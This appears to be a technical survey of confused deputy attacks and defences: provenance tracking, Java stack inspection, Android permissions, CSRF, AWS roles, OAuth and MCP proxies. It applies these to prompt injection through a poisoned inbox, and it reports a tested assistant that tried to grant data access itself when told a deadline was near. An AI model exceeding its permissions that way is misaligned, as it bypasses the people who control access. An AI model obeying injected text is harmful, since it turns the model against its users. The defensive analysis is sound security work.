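Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack in their language if the other two routes, the deputy's code and the starting memory, are closed as well. Neither may contain a capability for a location that interests the attacker but that the attacker cannot write directly. The deputy then never obtains such a capability and so cannot write to those locations, which keep the same values whatever the attacker does.

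These restrictions are a problem because a deputy usually exists to write to something its users cannot. The paper says they make the language useless for almost all practical purposes, and its *Technical appendix* (2016) says they "don't admit many useful programs".

The capability rules can also halt a program that is already safe. A deputy that always writes 1 to a protected record gives the attacker no control over the location or the value. But if the attacker's code merely computes a capability for a protected location, the system halts the whole program, including the deputy's harmless write.

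### Tracking copied values

The alternative is provenance tracking, which uses access control instead of capabilities and records where each value came from. Rajani and colleagues describe two versions. The simpler one, explicit-only tracking, follows values as a program reads and copies them.

The system labels every value with a principal that represents its integrity. This label is no higher than the owner of any location the program read to get the value. A constant in the code gets the highest label. When a program reads a location, the result gets the highest label that is at or below both the location's owner and the label of the capability used to read it. A number that the deputy reads from the attacker's form therefore gets the attacker's label, not the deputy's.

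When a program writes to a location $r$ with owner $O(r)$, the system checks the label $\ell_{cap}$ of the write capability and the label $\ell_{val}$ of the new value:

$$\ell_{cap} \sqcap \ell_{val} \ge O(r)$$

The symbol $\sqcap$ means the highest principal at or below both labels. In words, data from a less trusted source must not affect a write to a more trusted location.

This check stops the compiler attack because the deputy reads the capability from `out`, which the attacker owns. An honest customer can still use the compiler, because the customer's output file has the same low owner as the label on the capability. The check also stops the value attack, in which the number 42 has a low label, and the stored-capability attack, in which both the number and the capability have low labels.

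It misses the branch attack. The numbers 41 and 42 and the capability in the deputy's code are all constants with the highest label. The attacker's `flag` never becomes part of the value, so its low label has no effect on the write.

The formal guarantee therefore still requires that the deputy's code contain no capabilities for the protected locations. Memory that the attacker can write may contain them, because anything the deputy reads from there gets a low label, but more trusted memory may not. These conditions are a modest improvement on those for capabilities. In practice, the check also stops some attacks outside the guarantee, such as the value attack, in which the deputy's code contains the capability.

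Explicit-only tracking also stops some harmless programs. Suppose a program contains no attacker code and copies a value from a less trusted location to a more trusted one. Nothing can go wrong, and the capability rules would allow the program to run, but explicit-only tracking halts it because the value's label is too low. The label depends on who owns the value's source, whether or not an attacker changed the value.

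### Tracking control flow

Full provenance tracking adds a label for the program's current position, which records what influenced the decision to reach that point. It starts at the highest level. When the program enters a branch or loop, the system lowers the label to take account of the condition that the program tested. Every write must then satisfy

$$\ell_{cap} \sqcap \ell_{val} \sqcap pc \ge O(r)$$

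where $pc$ is the label of the current position. In the branch attack, the deputy reads `flag` and enters a branch, so $pc$ drops to the attacker's level. The system then refuses to write either 41 or 42 to the record.

When the program leaves the branch, the system restores the earlier label. Without this step, a single untrusted condition would block every later write to a protected location. Branches can contain other branches, so the system keeps a stack of labels and removes the top one at the end of each branch.

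Rajani and colleagues proved that full tracking prevents all confused deputy attacks in their language, with no conditions on the deputy's code or the starting memory. They did this by proving a stronger property, non-interference, which requires that untrusted data never affect trusted locations. According to the *Technical appendix*, the result also extends to programs that can calculate references, so attackers gain nothing by guessing addresses.

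The paper describes the result as unconditional, but Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, points out that this applies only to the small language and its rules. The definition also ignores runs that don't finish. If a deputy writes 41 to the record when `flag` is true and otherwise does nothing, the attacker can set `flag` to true and make the system halt the deputy. Halting the deputy protects the record but lets the attacker shut down the service.

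The following table compares the four attacks and three harmless programs. "Halted" means that the system stops a program that could do no damage.

| Program | Access control | Capabilities | Explicit-only tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler attack | succeeds | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Value attack | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| Branch attack | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | stopped |
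| Stored-capability attack | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| Deputy always writes 1 | runs | can be halted | runs | runs |
| Copy from a less trusted location, no attacker's code | runs | runs | halted | halted |
| Branch on a less trusted location, no attacker's code | runs | runs | runs | halted |

Rajani and colleagues did not measure how much these systems slow programs down. They say their capability rules require a lot of computation, because the system has to check every value. Explicit-only tracking needs a label on each value, and full tracking also needs the stack. They expect explicit-only tracking to be far more efficient, and give this as a reason to consider it despite the attacks it misses.

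### Endorsement and the billing file

Full tracking on its own would prevent the compiler from billing customers. In the paper's version of Hardy's story, the compiler calculates a charge from the customer's source code and writes it to the billing file. The source code has a low label, so the charge does too, and the system blocks the write. The customer should be able to influence the bill, since a longer program may cost more to compile, but shouldn't be able to choose the amount freely.

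Rajani and colleagues let programmers mark a block as endorsed, which means that the deputy deliberately acts on data from someone less trusted:

```
attacker { any code }
deputy   { (contents of out) := compile(contents of src) }
endorsed { bill := price(contents of src) }
```

An endorsed block skips the label check, although it still cannot write to locations above its own principal's authority. The revised definition applies separately to each unbroken series of unendorsed blocks. The billing write no longer counts as an attack, but the attacker's block and the compiling block that precede it still form a series of their own. Under access control, that series fails the definition because the attacker can put a capability for a protected file in `out`.

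Endorsement makes the programmer responsible for part of the problem. The theorem does not cover what happens inside an endorsed block, so it would still hold if the programmer wrote `bill := contents of form` there and let customers set their own charges. Someone has to check that `price` produces only legitimate amounts. But a reviewer can concentrate on the endorsed blocks instead of every write in the program.

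Other approaches need a similar exception. Gallo's model tracks authority instead of influence. Each event in a program carries a set of permitted operations, and an ordinary step can keep or shrink the set but never enlarge it. Where two chains of events meet, only the operations permitted by both remain permitted. All four attacks then fail for the same reason, provided the attacker's request lacked the necessary permission. This proof rests mostly on the rule, which helps only if the system records every causal link between request and effect. The rule would also block the compiler's billing write, so Gallo requires an explicit, authorised event for any step that adds authority.

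*Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes functions that let untrusted code affect trusted state as indispensable but dangerous. Applications could not use an operating system without them, since every system call lets an application influence the kernel. In one example, a host program runs tools for an AI application. The host carries out an action the user has approved, sends the result to the conversation through a third party's function, and then marks the approval as used. The third party's function can call the host again before the host marks the approval, so a single approval lets the action run several times. Each call uses a function that outsiders are allowed to call, and the harm comes from the timing. The paper's solution is a lock that rejects calls from untrusted code until the host has finished.

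The same host is open to a confused deputy attack by explicit designation. The third party supplies the host's own privileged function for running tools in place of the function that sends results to the conversation. The host then passes a tool's output to the privileged function, and if that output proposes another action, the host carries it out without separate approval. To prevent this, the host marks the call as dependent on untrusted input, and the privileged function rejects it.

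Ren and colleagues define confused deputy attacks by who may call a function, whereas Rajani and colleagues' 2016 definition compares final values. Rajani and colleagues' rules also apply to the attacker's code as well as the deputy's, which is unrealistic when the attacker owns a separate computer. Ren and colleagues avoid this assumption by putting all the checks in the honest code. They used the proof checker Lean to verify that attackers who lie about what their functions do gain no advantage over attackers who follow the rules. They also proved the reverse, to exclude a trivial system that rejects every call. Both papers' proofs cover integrity but not confidentiality.

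### Where prompt injection fits

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes indirect prompt injection as data that an agent reinterprets as an instruction with the user's authority. Rajani and colleagues wrote before such agents existed, but their definitions suggest that the attack works mostly by implicit designation.

In the example of the manager with the poisoned inbox, the outbox can be treated as a protected location that the stranger cannot write to. The agent already has a tool for sending email, so the stranger doesn't have to supply a capability. The stranger's text affects whether the agent sends a message, as in the branch attack, and what the message contains, as in the value attack. Influencing the address is closer to the compiler attack, because the address names a destination. Giving the agent separate capabilities for approved recipients would prevent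 the stranger from adding a new address, but not from influencing what those recipients receive.

Explicit-only tracking would catch an agent that copies an address from the stranger's email into a tool call. It could miss an agent that reads a customer's complaint and chooses between two fixed calls, to approve or refuse a refund. Neither call contains text from the complaint, but a persuasive or malicious complaint can still determine which one the agent makes.

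Full tracking would catch this too, but it works poorly for language models. In the small language, the system can restore the earlier label when a branch ends, but a language model has no such point, because everything it writes after reading the complaint may depend on the complaint. The label would stay low, and every later write to a protected location would need endorsement. The definition would also need to change. A model that samples its output can produce different results from the same input, so a test would have to compare probabilities instead of single final values.

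Endorsement would therefore have to cover much more for an AI agent than for the compiler. A refund agent is meant to let a customer's complaint influence a payment, so blocking all such influence would defeat its purpose. Whoever deploys the agent has to endorse some of that influence and decide which refunds a complaint can cause and how large they can be.

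## How operating systems and browsers record who made a request

Full provenance tracking labels every value, which requires changes throughout the software. Operating systems and browsers mostly record only which program or web page made a request. Trusted software on the same machine has to write this record, because a requester that wrote its own could impersonate one with more rights.

### Java's call stack

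In the 1990s, web browsers ran applets, small Java programs delivered with web pages, in the same process as trusted libraries that could use the user's files. The operating system applied one set of rights to the whole process, so the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs, had to determine whether a request came from an applet.

It did this with the call stack. When one procedure calls another, the virtual machine adds a frame to the stack, and it removes the frame when the call returns. The stack therefore lists every call still in progress. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, describe how Netscape, Microsoft and Sun used this list. Each frame carries the identity of whoever supplied its code. Before a library does something dangerous, such as opening a file, it runs a check that works through the frames:

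```
for each frame, newest first:
    if policy forbids this frame's code to use the resource: refuse
    if this frame has enabled the privilege: allow
    if this frame has disabled the privilege: refuse
at the end of the stack: Netscape refuses, Sun and Microsoft allow
```

If an applet calls a library that deletes files, Java searches the call stack past the library's frame, reaches the applet's frame and blocks the deletion because the applet lacks permission. The applet can't hide its frame, because the virtual machine maintains the stack and Java's type rules stop programs from writing to arbitrary memory.

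Sometimes a library needs rights that its caller lacks. Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486*, a proposal to retire this system, gives the example of an application that has no permission to read files but asks for the local time. The library has to read a time-zone file to answer. It first enables its own privilege, which in Sun's version means running the code inside a doPrivileged block. The search then stops at the library's frame and never reaches the application. The extra privilege ends when the frame returns.

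Hardy's compiler would need a privileged block around the code that writes statistics. The debugging output would stay outside the block, so the check would find the customer's frame and prevent the compiler from opening (SYSX)BILL. Unlike with Tymshare's "switch hats" call, the restrictive authority is the default if the programmer does nothing. But if someone put the debugging output inside the privileged block, the attack would work again, because the check covers only who is calling, not where the file name came from.

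### What the stack forgets

The stack has no record of calls that have finished. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, show the consequence with a trusted program that asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes that file:

```
name = plugin.temp_file()    # returns the path of a password file
delete(name)
```

The plug-in has no right to delete files, but by the time the program calls delete(), the plug-in has returned and its frame is no longer on the stack. The check finds only trusted code, and the program deletes the password file. A plug-in can get the same result by returning an object that deletes the file when the program later uses it, or by changing the stored file name and then raising an error that sends the program into its clean-up code.

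Abadi and Fournet object to relying on the program to check the name, because the calling code may be a library whose programmers never considered such attacks. They add that people liked stack inspection partly because it protected such libraries without a rewrite.

They propose history-based access control instead. The system keeps a set of current rights $C$ for the running program, and each piece of code has a fixed set of rights $S$ that depends on where it came from. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system updates the current rights:

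$$C := C \cap S$$

The program doesn't regain the right to delete files when the plug-in returns, so its call to delete() fails. The current rights behave much like the position label in full provenance tracking, except that the system doesn't raise them again when the untrusted part ends. The deletion therefore fails even if the plug-in returns only "yes" or "no" to a program deciding whether to delete something.

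Under this rule, the program can no longer delete files after calling a plug-in, whether the plug-in returns a malicious path or a colour scheme. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007) accept that the approach is safe but object that it may stop code that has proper authorisation. Abadi and Fournet's remedy is a form of endorsement, using a construct called Accept. The programmer wraps the plug-in call in Accept and checks the result, and the program then regains the rights that the call removed. Abadi and Fournet predicted that few calls in existing libraries would need Accept, but they had not yet built the design into a full runtime. A second construct, Grant, does the job of Java's privileged block.

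An AI agent receives a poisoned email as the result of a call it made itself, just as the program receives the file name. If a stack check ran when the agent sent out the customer data, it would find the manager's request and the agent, but not the email's author. David C's rule for lowering a model's privileges amounts to history-based access control, so the agent loses its rights even after receiving a harmless email.

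Java no longer offers even stack inspection. Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager, the component that enforced it, and according to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, doPrivileged now just runs the code it contains. Mullan and Buckley explain that the Security Manager was always off by default, that very few applications turned it on, and that most of those granted every permission to all their code. Yet more than 1,000 library methods had to check permissions in case someone had enabled it, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges. Mullan and Buckley recommend replacing it with containers and operating-system sandboxes. These limit what a whole process can do, but they can't distinguish a library's own request from one prompted by a plug-in in the same process.

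### How Android apps lent out their permissions

Android runs each app under its own user identity, with its own permissions. Apps communicate through messages called Intents, and a developer can make part of an app public so that other apps can send Intents to it. An app that answers an Intent might use a permission that the sender lacks.

In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) examined 872 apps to learn how common this was: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it held sensitive permissions and had a public component that could run in the background and required no permission from the sender. By this measure, 320 apps (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

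An at-risk app isn't necessarily vulnerable, since its code might check the sender's permissions while running, or its public component might do nothing sensitive. But of 50 randomly selected apps with public components, only one used such a permission check to protect a public component.

The researchers looked for real vulnerabilities by disassembling the at-risk core apps and searching for paths from a public entry point to a protected system function. They then wrote test attacks for the paths they found, which produced 15 working attacks on 5 of the 16 core apps. All 15 ran in the background without showing the user anything. The search could not follow some common programming patterns, so more attacks were probably possible.

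The phone's Settings app was one of the five. Its buttons for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking sent a message to another part of the same app, but that part accepted the message from any app, so an app with no permissions could switch these functions on or off. The clock app had a public service for playing alarms, and a request for an alarm with no end time made the phone ring and vibrate until the user killed the process.

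Most of these developers probably never meant to offer a service to other apps. Android 2.2 made this mistake easy because a component that listed the Intents it could handle became public unless the developer said otherwise. Apps built for Android 12 or later must state whether such a component is public. This prevents some accidents, but an app that offers a public service on purpose can still become a confused deputy.

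### One request through two remedies

Felt and colleagues proposed IPC Inspection (IPC stands for inter-process communication), which lowers an app's permissions when it receives a message. If requester $R$ sends a message to deputy $D$ at time $t$, the deputy's permissions $P$ become

$$P_t(D) = P_{t-1}(D) \cap P_{t-1}(R)$$

The deputy keeps only the permissions that it and the requester both have. If it then sends a message to a third app, that app's permissions are reduced in the same way, so a requester gains no permissions by going through a chain of deputies.

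The second design, *Quire* (Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, 2011), also modifies Android. It does not change the deputy's permissions, but attaches to each message a list of the apps that led to it. The service that controls a sensitive resource checks every app on the list.

In their example, a hostile app can't read the phone's precise location, so it calls a mapping app that can. On an ordinary Android phone of the time, the location service receives the mapping app's request, checks that the mapping app has permission, and returns the location.

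With IPC Inspection, Android detects that the hostile app has fewer permissions than the mapping app. It starts a second copy of the mapping app without the location permission and delivers the message to that copy. When the copy requests the location, Android denies the request. The user can keep using the original, which still has all its permissions.

With Quire, the hostile app's message reaches the mapping app in the normal way. When the mapping app calls the location service, its message carries the chain "hostile app, mapping app". The service checks both apps' permissions and refuses the request because the hostile app has no location permission. The mapping app's developer doesn't have to recognise the danger, because the app passes on the chain automatically.

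Now suppose that the mapping app's developer wants to tell any app which city the phone is in, but not the street. In Quire, the mapping app can leave the requester off the chain and ask for the location under its own name. It receives the precise location, works out the city and returns only that. IPC Inspection doesn't allow this because its rules never raise an app's permissions, so the requester needs the location permission itself. The researchers suggest, however, that Android could ask the user to approve a single request.

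The same choice makes Quire easier to misuse. If the mapping app drops the requester from the chain and then returns the exact coordinates by mistake, Quire allows it. Felt and colleagues gave developers no way to restore permissions because they feared developers would do so whenever an error message appeared.

IPC Inspection can require apps to have permissions they would not otherwise need. Beer Cloud, an app that finds bars serving a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner to identify bottles. The scanner was a careful deputy because it prompted the user before scanning. Under IPC Inspection, Beer Cloud would have needed its own permission to use the camera, which it could then have used for other purposes. An app that reported which songs the user had played would have needed four more permissions to communicate with the phone's music player.

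Both systems miss requests that arrive as replies. Felt and colleagues considered lowering an app's permissions after it receives a reply, as history-based access control does, but decided against it because of apps like Beer Cloud. Beer Cloud reads a reply from a barcode scanner that has no location permission, so it would have lost the permission it needed to find a nearby bar. Neither system stops an app from handing over a location it saved earlier, because this involves no protected call and can only be caught by tracking the data itself.

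The operating system verifies the immediate caller in Quire's chain, but the earlier names are ordinary text that the caller could change. Dietz and colleagues argue that adding a false name is pointless because each extra name can only reduce what the request may do. Removing names leaves the caller with its own authority, which it could already use.

IPC Inspection stopped all the attacks that its designers had found on the core apps, without relying on the developers of those apps. Quire's prototype required developers to mark each method that should carry the chain and recompile the app, although Dietz and colleagues expected a finished version to include the chain in every message. The chain added about 70 microseconds to a call between two apps, a 21% slowdown for a call that did no other work. Passing a request through ten apps added about a millisecond.

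A chain of names doesn't protect the contents of a request, so Quire also lets an app attach a code, computed with a secret key, that the operating system can verify. Dietz and colleagues used this in a payment app called PayBuddy. To sell an item, a game writes a purchase order, adds its code and sends both to PayBuddy, which shows the user the price and the game's name. If the user agrees, the operating system forwards the order to PayBuddy's server along with the chain "game, PayBuddy". The server can then check that the order came from the game and that PayBuddy didn't alter the amount.

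### The browser as a deputy

Browsers act for many websites that don't trust each other, and they have similar problems with permissions. Felt and colleagues describe a user who permanently allows a video site to use the camera. The site starts recording and streaming as soon as it loads, so a hostile page can embed it in an invisible frame and start the camera without the user noticing. By 2011, the major browsers asked the user again before giving a framed site their location. Current browsers let a framed page from another site use the camera or location only if the outer page explicitly passes on that access and the user has given permission.

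Cookies cause a more common form of the problem. After a user logs in to a bank, the bank's server gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The browser includes the cookie in later requests to the bank, and the server uses it to check that the user is logged in. Browsers traditionally sent the cookie no matter which site's page had triggered the request. The cookie was therefore ambient authority, and the browser was a deputy that used it for any page that named the bank's address.

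In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page contains a form addressed to the bank and a script that submits it. The browser then sends something like this:

```
POST /transfer HTTP/1.1
Host: bank.example
Cookie: session=8f3a91
Origin: https://hostile.example
Sec-Fetch-Site: cross-site
Sec-Fetch-Mode: navigate

to=mallory&amount=500
```

The hostile page can't read the cookie, and browser rules stop it from reading the bank's reply. But if the server checks only the cookie, it accepts the request as the user's and makes the transfer, which is all the attacker wanted.

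**Secret form tokens.** The bank's server can put a random token in each form it sends out and record which session the token belongs to. When the form comes back, the server checks that its token matches the one recorded for that session. The browser doesn't add the token automatically, as it does the cookie, so the requester has to supply it. A hostile page can make the browser send a request, but it can't read the bank's pages to learn the token.

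Tokens don't help if an attacker tricks the user into submitting the bank's real form. In clickjacking, the hostile page loads that form in an invisible frame over a button that the user wants to press, so the user's click submits the form with the correct token. A malicious script injected into one of the bank's own pages can also read the token and use it.

The browser sets the Origin header, which gives the scheme, host and port of the page that made the request. Scripts on the page can't change it. The server compares the header with its own address and refuses the request if they differ. Dietz and colleagues describe Quire's chain, which lists every requester, as a generalisation of this header, which names only one.

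Browsers always send the Origin header with form submissions that use POST, the usual method for changing something on a server. They normally leave it out when the user follows a link or the page loads an image. If the bank accepts transfers through an ordinary link, its server has no Origin header to check. A hostile page can also make the browser send "null" in place of an address by submitting the form from a restricted frame. A server that treats "null" as harmless will accept the forged transfer.

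**SameSite cookies.** The bank sets a SameSite rule when it creates the cookie, and the browser enforces it. With the value Strict, the browser sends the cookie only with requests that come from the same site. With Lax, it also sends the cookie when the user follows a link from another site, so the user arrives at the bank logged in. With either value, the browser leaves the cookie out of the forged form submission, so the server treats the request as coming from someone who hasn't logged in. Both values also stop the clickjacking attack, because the browser doesn't send the cookie when it loads a bank page inside another site's frame.

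A site includes all its subdomains, however, so if an attacker takes over a forgotten server at old.bank.example, requests from there to www.bank.example still carry the cookie. The Origin header would show which subdomain sent the request. Lax has the same weakness as the Origin check when a bank changes data in response to a link. Browsers differ in how they treat cookies for which the site chose no SameSite value. Chrome assumes Lax, but for the first two minutes after the cookie is set, it still sends the cookie when another site's form takes the user to the bank with POST.

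Another version of the attack doesn't need a cookie. The hostile page submits the login form with the attacker's username and password, and the user continues in the attacker's account without noticing, perhaps adding a payment card to it. An Origin check can prevent the forged login, but SameSite can't because there is no cookie to withhold.

Browsers now also send Fetch Metadata headers, which describe how a request came about. The most useful one here is Sec-Fetch-Site, which can be "same-origin", "same-site", "cross-site" or "none". "None" means the user started the request directly, for example by typing an address. Scripts can't set these headers either. Unlike Origin, Sec-Fetch-Site also accompanies requests from links and images, and a server can interpret it without knowing its own public address.

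The standard library of the programming language Go has included a check based on these headers since version 1.25. Leaving out the exceptions that a developer can configure, it works like this:

```
if the method is GET, HEAD or OPTIONS: allow
if Sec-Fetch-Site is present: allow only "same-origin" or "none"
if Origin is present: allow only if its host matches this server
otherwise: allow
```

The first line lets through requests that are only supposed to read data, so a bank that lets a link trigger a transfer remains exposed. The last line lets through requests from programs that aren't browsers, which have no user's cookies to misuse, but also from old browsers that send neither header. Browsers send Fetch Metadata only over secure connections (with an exception for testing on the same machine), so the check still looks at Origin.

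None of these defences helps if a hostile page can influence what the bank's own script requests. Suppose the bank's page reads part of its own web address to decide which action to request, and an attacker gives the user a link with the transfer action in that part. When the user follows the link, the bank's script sends the transfer request with the correct token and cookie. The Origin header gives the bank's address, and Sec-Fetch-Site is "same-origin". These records are all accurate, because the bank's page did make the request, but the attacker chose the action.

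## How cloud services and AI agents pass on whose authority they use

Android and web browsers can record who made a request because the request passes through them. When one company's program calls another's over a network, the two share no such software, and the sender can write any name in the request. The receiver can rely on a statement about the request's origin if a party it trusts has signed the statement. Otherwise, it has to authenticate the sender and trust it to report accurately whose request it is passing on.

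### A role name that belongs to another customer

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to companies, each with its own account. Suppose a monitoring company needs to read data in AWS customers' accounts to help them reduce their bills. A customer, Ash, creates a role, which is a set of permissions that another program can take on temporarily. Ash's policy for the role allows the monitoring company to take it on. Ash then gives the company the role's identifier, such as `arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/CostReader`.

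A second customer, Birch, signs up and enters Ash's identifier instead of its own. The identifier isn't hard to guess, since it consists of an account number and a role name that the monitoring company may suggest to every customer. The monitoring company requests the role from AWS, which grants it because Ash trusts the company, and Birch sees Ash's data. The monitoring company is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, which opened a file that a customer had named but had no right to use.

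AWS's remedy is the external ID. The monitoring company generates a different ID for each customer and stores it in the customer's record. Ash adds its ID to the role's policy:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::999988887777:root"},
"Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
"Condition": {"StringEquals": {"sts:ExternalId": "c-4810"}}
```

The second line names the monitoring company's account. Whenever the company asks for a role, it sends the ID of the customer it is working for:

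```
working for Ash:    CostReader in 111122223333, ID c-4810    allowed
working for Birch:  CostReader in 111122223333, ID c-7356    refused
```

The ID doesn't have to be secret. If Birch learns that Ash's ID is c-4810, Birch still can't make the monitoring company send that ID, because the company looks up the ID from the account Birch logged in to. Birch could send the correct ID to AWS itself, but the policy allows requests only from the monitoring company. AWS uses the ID to identify whose request the company is carrying out, and the company proves its own identity separately.

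This fails if customers choose their own IDs, because Birch could choose Ash's. It also fails if Ash leaves out the condition, since AWS then ignores any ID the company sends. AWS therefore advises providers to test each new role without the correct ID and to reject the role if the request succeeds. The ID does not protect Ash from the monitoring company itself, which can send any customer's ID.

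### Calls between services in the same cloud

AWS's own services can be confused in the same way. CloudTrail, which logs activity in an account, writes its logs to a storage bucket, so the bucket's policy must let CloudTrail write there. If the policy names only the service, a stranger can set up a log in their own account and give CloudTrail the name of Ash's bucket. Because CloudTrail has permission to write to that bucket, the stranger's logs end up among Ash's.

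When CloudTrail calls the storage service, it reports which log it is writing and which account owns that log. Ash can test both values in the bucket's policy:

```
"Principal": {"Service": "cloudtrail.amazonaws.com"},
"Action": "s3:PutObject",
"Condition": {"StringEquals": {
  "aws:SourceAccount": "111122223333",
  "aws:SourceArn": "arn:aws:cloudtrail:eu-west-1:111122223333:trail/audit"
}}
```

The source-resource condition, `aws:SourceArn`, is narrower because it accepts only one log rather than every log in the account. In this example, it makes the source-account condition redundant because the log's identifier contains the account number. Some identifiers, such as `arn:aws:s3:::ash-photos` for a storage bucket, don't contain one. If Ash deletes that bucket, a stranger may be able to create another with the same name. A policy that checked only the identifier would then accept calls made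 for the stranger's bucket, so AWS tells customers to check the account as well.

Both conditions identify an account or a resource in it, not a person. If the policy checked only the account, an employee of Ash who can create logs but isn't allowed to write to the bucket could still get CloudTrail to write there.

### Keeping the user and the acting service apart

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user approves the access at an authorization server, which issues a string called an access token. The application attaches the token to its requests. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them.

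Now suppose that the application has to call a further service to do what the user asked. OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets it swap the token it has for one meant for that service. An AI agent that acts for a manager and needs to read invoices might send the following, apart from some fields that give each token's type:

```
grant_type    = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
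subject_token = the manager's token
actor_token   = the agent's token
audience      = invoice-service
scope         = invoices:read
```

The authorization server checks both tokens and returns a new one, usually signed, with contents like these:

```
{ "sub": "manager",
  "act": {"sub": "orchestrator"},
  "aud": "invoice-service",
  "scope": "invoices:read" }
```

The `sub` field names the manager, and the `act` field names the agent making the request on the manager's behalf. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token has no `act` field. An invoice service that receives such a token can't distinguish the agent from the manager, so it has to give the agent whatever rights the token gives the manager. Its logs also show the manager reading the invoices.

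The distinction can matter even when nobody is attacking. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. If it had been using an administrator's account, it would have succeeded, and the log would have shown the decision as the administrator's. If the token names both the user and the assistant, the application can stop the assistant from changing permissions, whoever it is acting for.

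An `act` field can contain another `act` field, so a token can list every service that has handled a request. Under RFC 8693, however, only the user and the most recent actor may affect the decision to allow access, and earlier actors are listed only for information. Quire, by contrast, requires every Android app in the chain to have permission. A service with few rights can therefore pass a request to one with more, and the token's history won't reduce what the request may do. The authorization server has to impose any reduction when it issues the new token. The requester may ask for a narrower scope, but the standard doesn't require one. Dantuluri and Sundi accordingly rate token exchange as fully able to record a chain of delegation but only partly able to narrow authority along it.

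### Macaroons

With token exchange, an agent must contact the authorization server each time it passes on a request. Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues presented in 2014, let the agent restrict a token without contacting the server. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature made with a keyed hash, or HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short string. Nobody can compute the string without the key or work out the key from the string.

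The service that issues the macaroon has a secret key $K$. It computes a first signature from the identifier, and each caveat $c_i$ then produces a new signature from the one before:

$$\sigma_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \mathrm{id})$$

$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The macaroon contains only the latest signature. Suppose an invoice service gives an agent a macaroon that already has the caveat $c_1$ and the signature $\sigma_1$. The agent wants a second agent to read some invoices before noon, so it adds two caveats:

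```
id:         invoices-52
c1:         folder = 2026-09
c2:         operation = read
c3:         time < 2026-10-08 12:00
signature:  σ3
```

To add $c_2$, the first agent uses $\sigma_1$ as the key and gets $\sigma_2$. It then uses $\sigma_2$ to add $c_3$ and passes the macaroon to the second agent with $\sigma_3$. The second agent can add a fourth caveat in the same way, but it can't remove the time limit $c_3$. A macaroon without $c_3$ needs the signature $\sigma_2$, which the second agent never received and can't calculate from $\sigma_3$. When the second agent presents the macaroon, the invoice service starts from $K$, recomputes each signature in turn, and checks that the last one matches and that every caveat is satisfied.

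The first agent still has the broader macaroon, so the restrictions bind only agents further along the chain. The signature also doesn't show who added a caveat. A thief can use a stolen macaroon unless a caveat ties it to a particular holder, for example by requiring proof from a login service. A service also needs the key $K$ to check a macaroon. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so other services can check its tokens without being able to issue them.

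### An attack on agents' connections to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth to connect agents to tools over the web. The agent's software is the client, and a program that offers tools is an MCP server. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The current specification is dated 28 July 2026, and the MCP roadmap gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version.

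Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's service, such as online file storage. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on proxies that have a single client ID at the storage company and use it for every agent. The proxy must also let new clients register automatically. Each client gives the proxy a redirect address, where the user's browser will deliver an authorization code, a short-lived string that the client exchanges for an access token. The attack works like this:

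1. The user connects a legitimate agent through the proxy. The storage company asks whether the proxy may use the account, the user agrees, and the company stores a cookie in the browser to remember the answer.
2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives attacker.example as its redirect address. The attacker then sends the user a link that starts the authorization process for this client.
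3. The user follows the link, and the proxy sends the browser to the storage company with the usual client ID. The storage company finds its cookie and doesn't ask the user again.
4. The storage company sends an authorization code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a token. The proxy then issues its own code for the attacker's client, and the browser delivers that code to attacker.example.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token from the proxy and can now use the storage account as the user.

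The storage company got the user's consent for the proxy, but the shared client ID doesn't show which agent the proxy is serving. AWS had the same gap before the monitoring company added external IDs. MCP also requires PKCE, which lets only the party that started an authorization complete it, but this doesn't help here because the attacker's client started the authorization.

To prevent this, the proxy must get the user's consent itself, separately for each client, before it sends the user to the storage company. Its consent page must name the client, list the permissions and show the redirect address. Other sites must not be able to load the page in a frame, since that would allow clickjacking. The proxy keeps a record of which clients each user has approved, and it accepts a redirect address only if it exactly matches the registered one.

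The proxy stores a random value in the browser and includes it in its request to the storage company, then later checks that the returning browser has the same value. It should store the value only after the user approves. Otherwise, an attacker can craft a link that skips the consent page and still passes this check.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) deprecates automatic registration, keeping it only for compatibility with older authorization servers. Clients should now identify themselves by a web address where they publish a description of themselves. This gives the user a domain name to recognise, but an attacker can publish a description too, so a proxy still has good reason to ask the user about each client.

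### The ban on passing tokens through

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from forwarding the token it received from an agent to another company's service. The server must reject any token that was not issued for it, and it must get a separate token from the other service's authorization server before calling that service.

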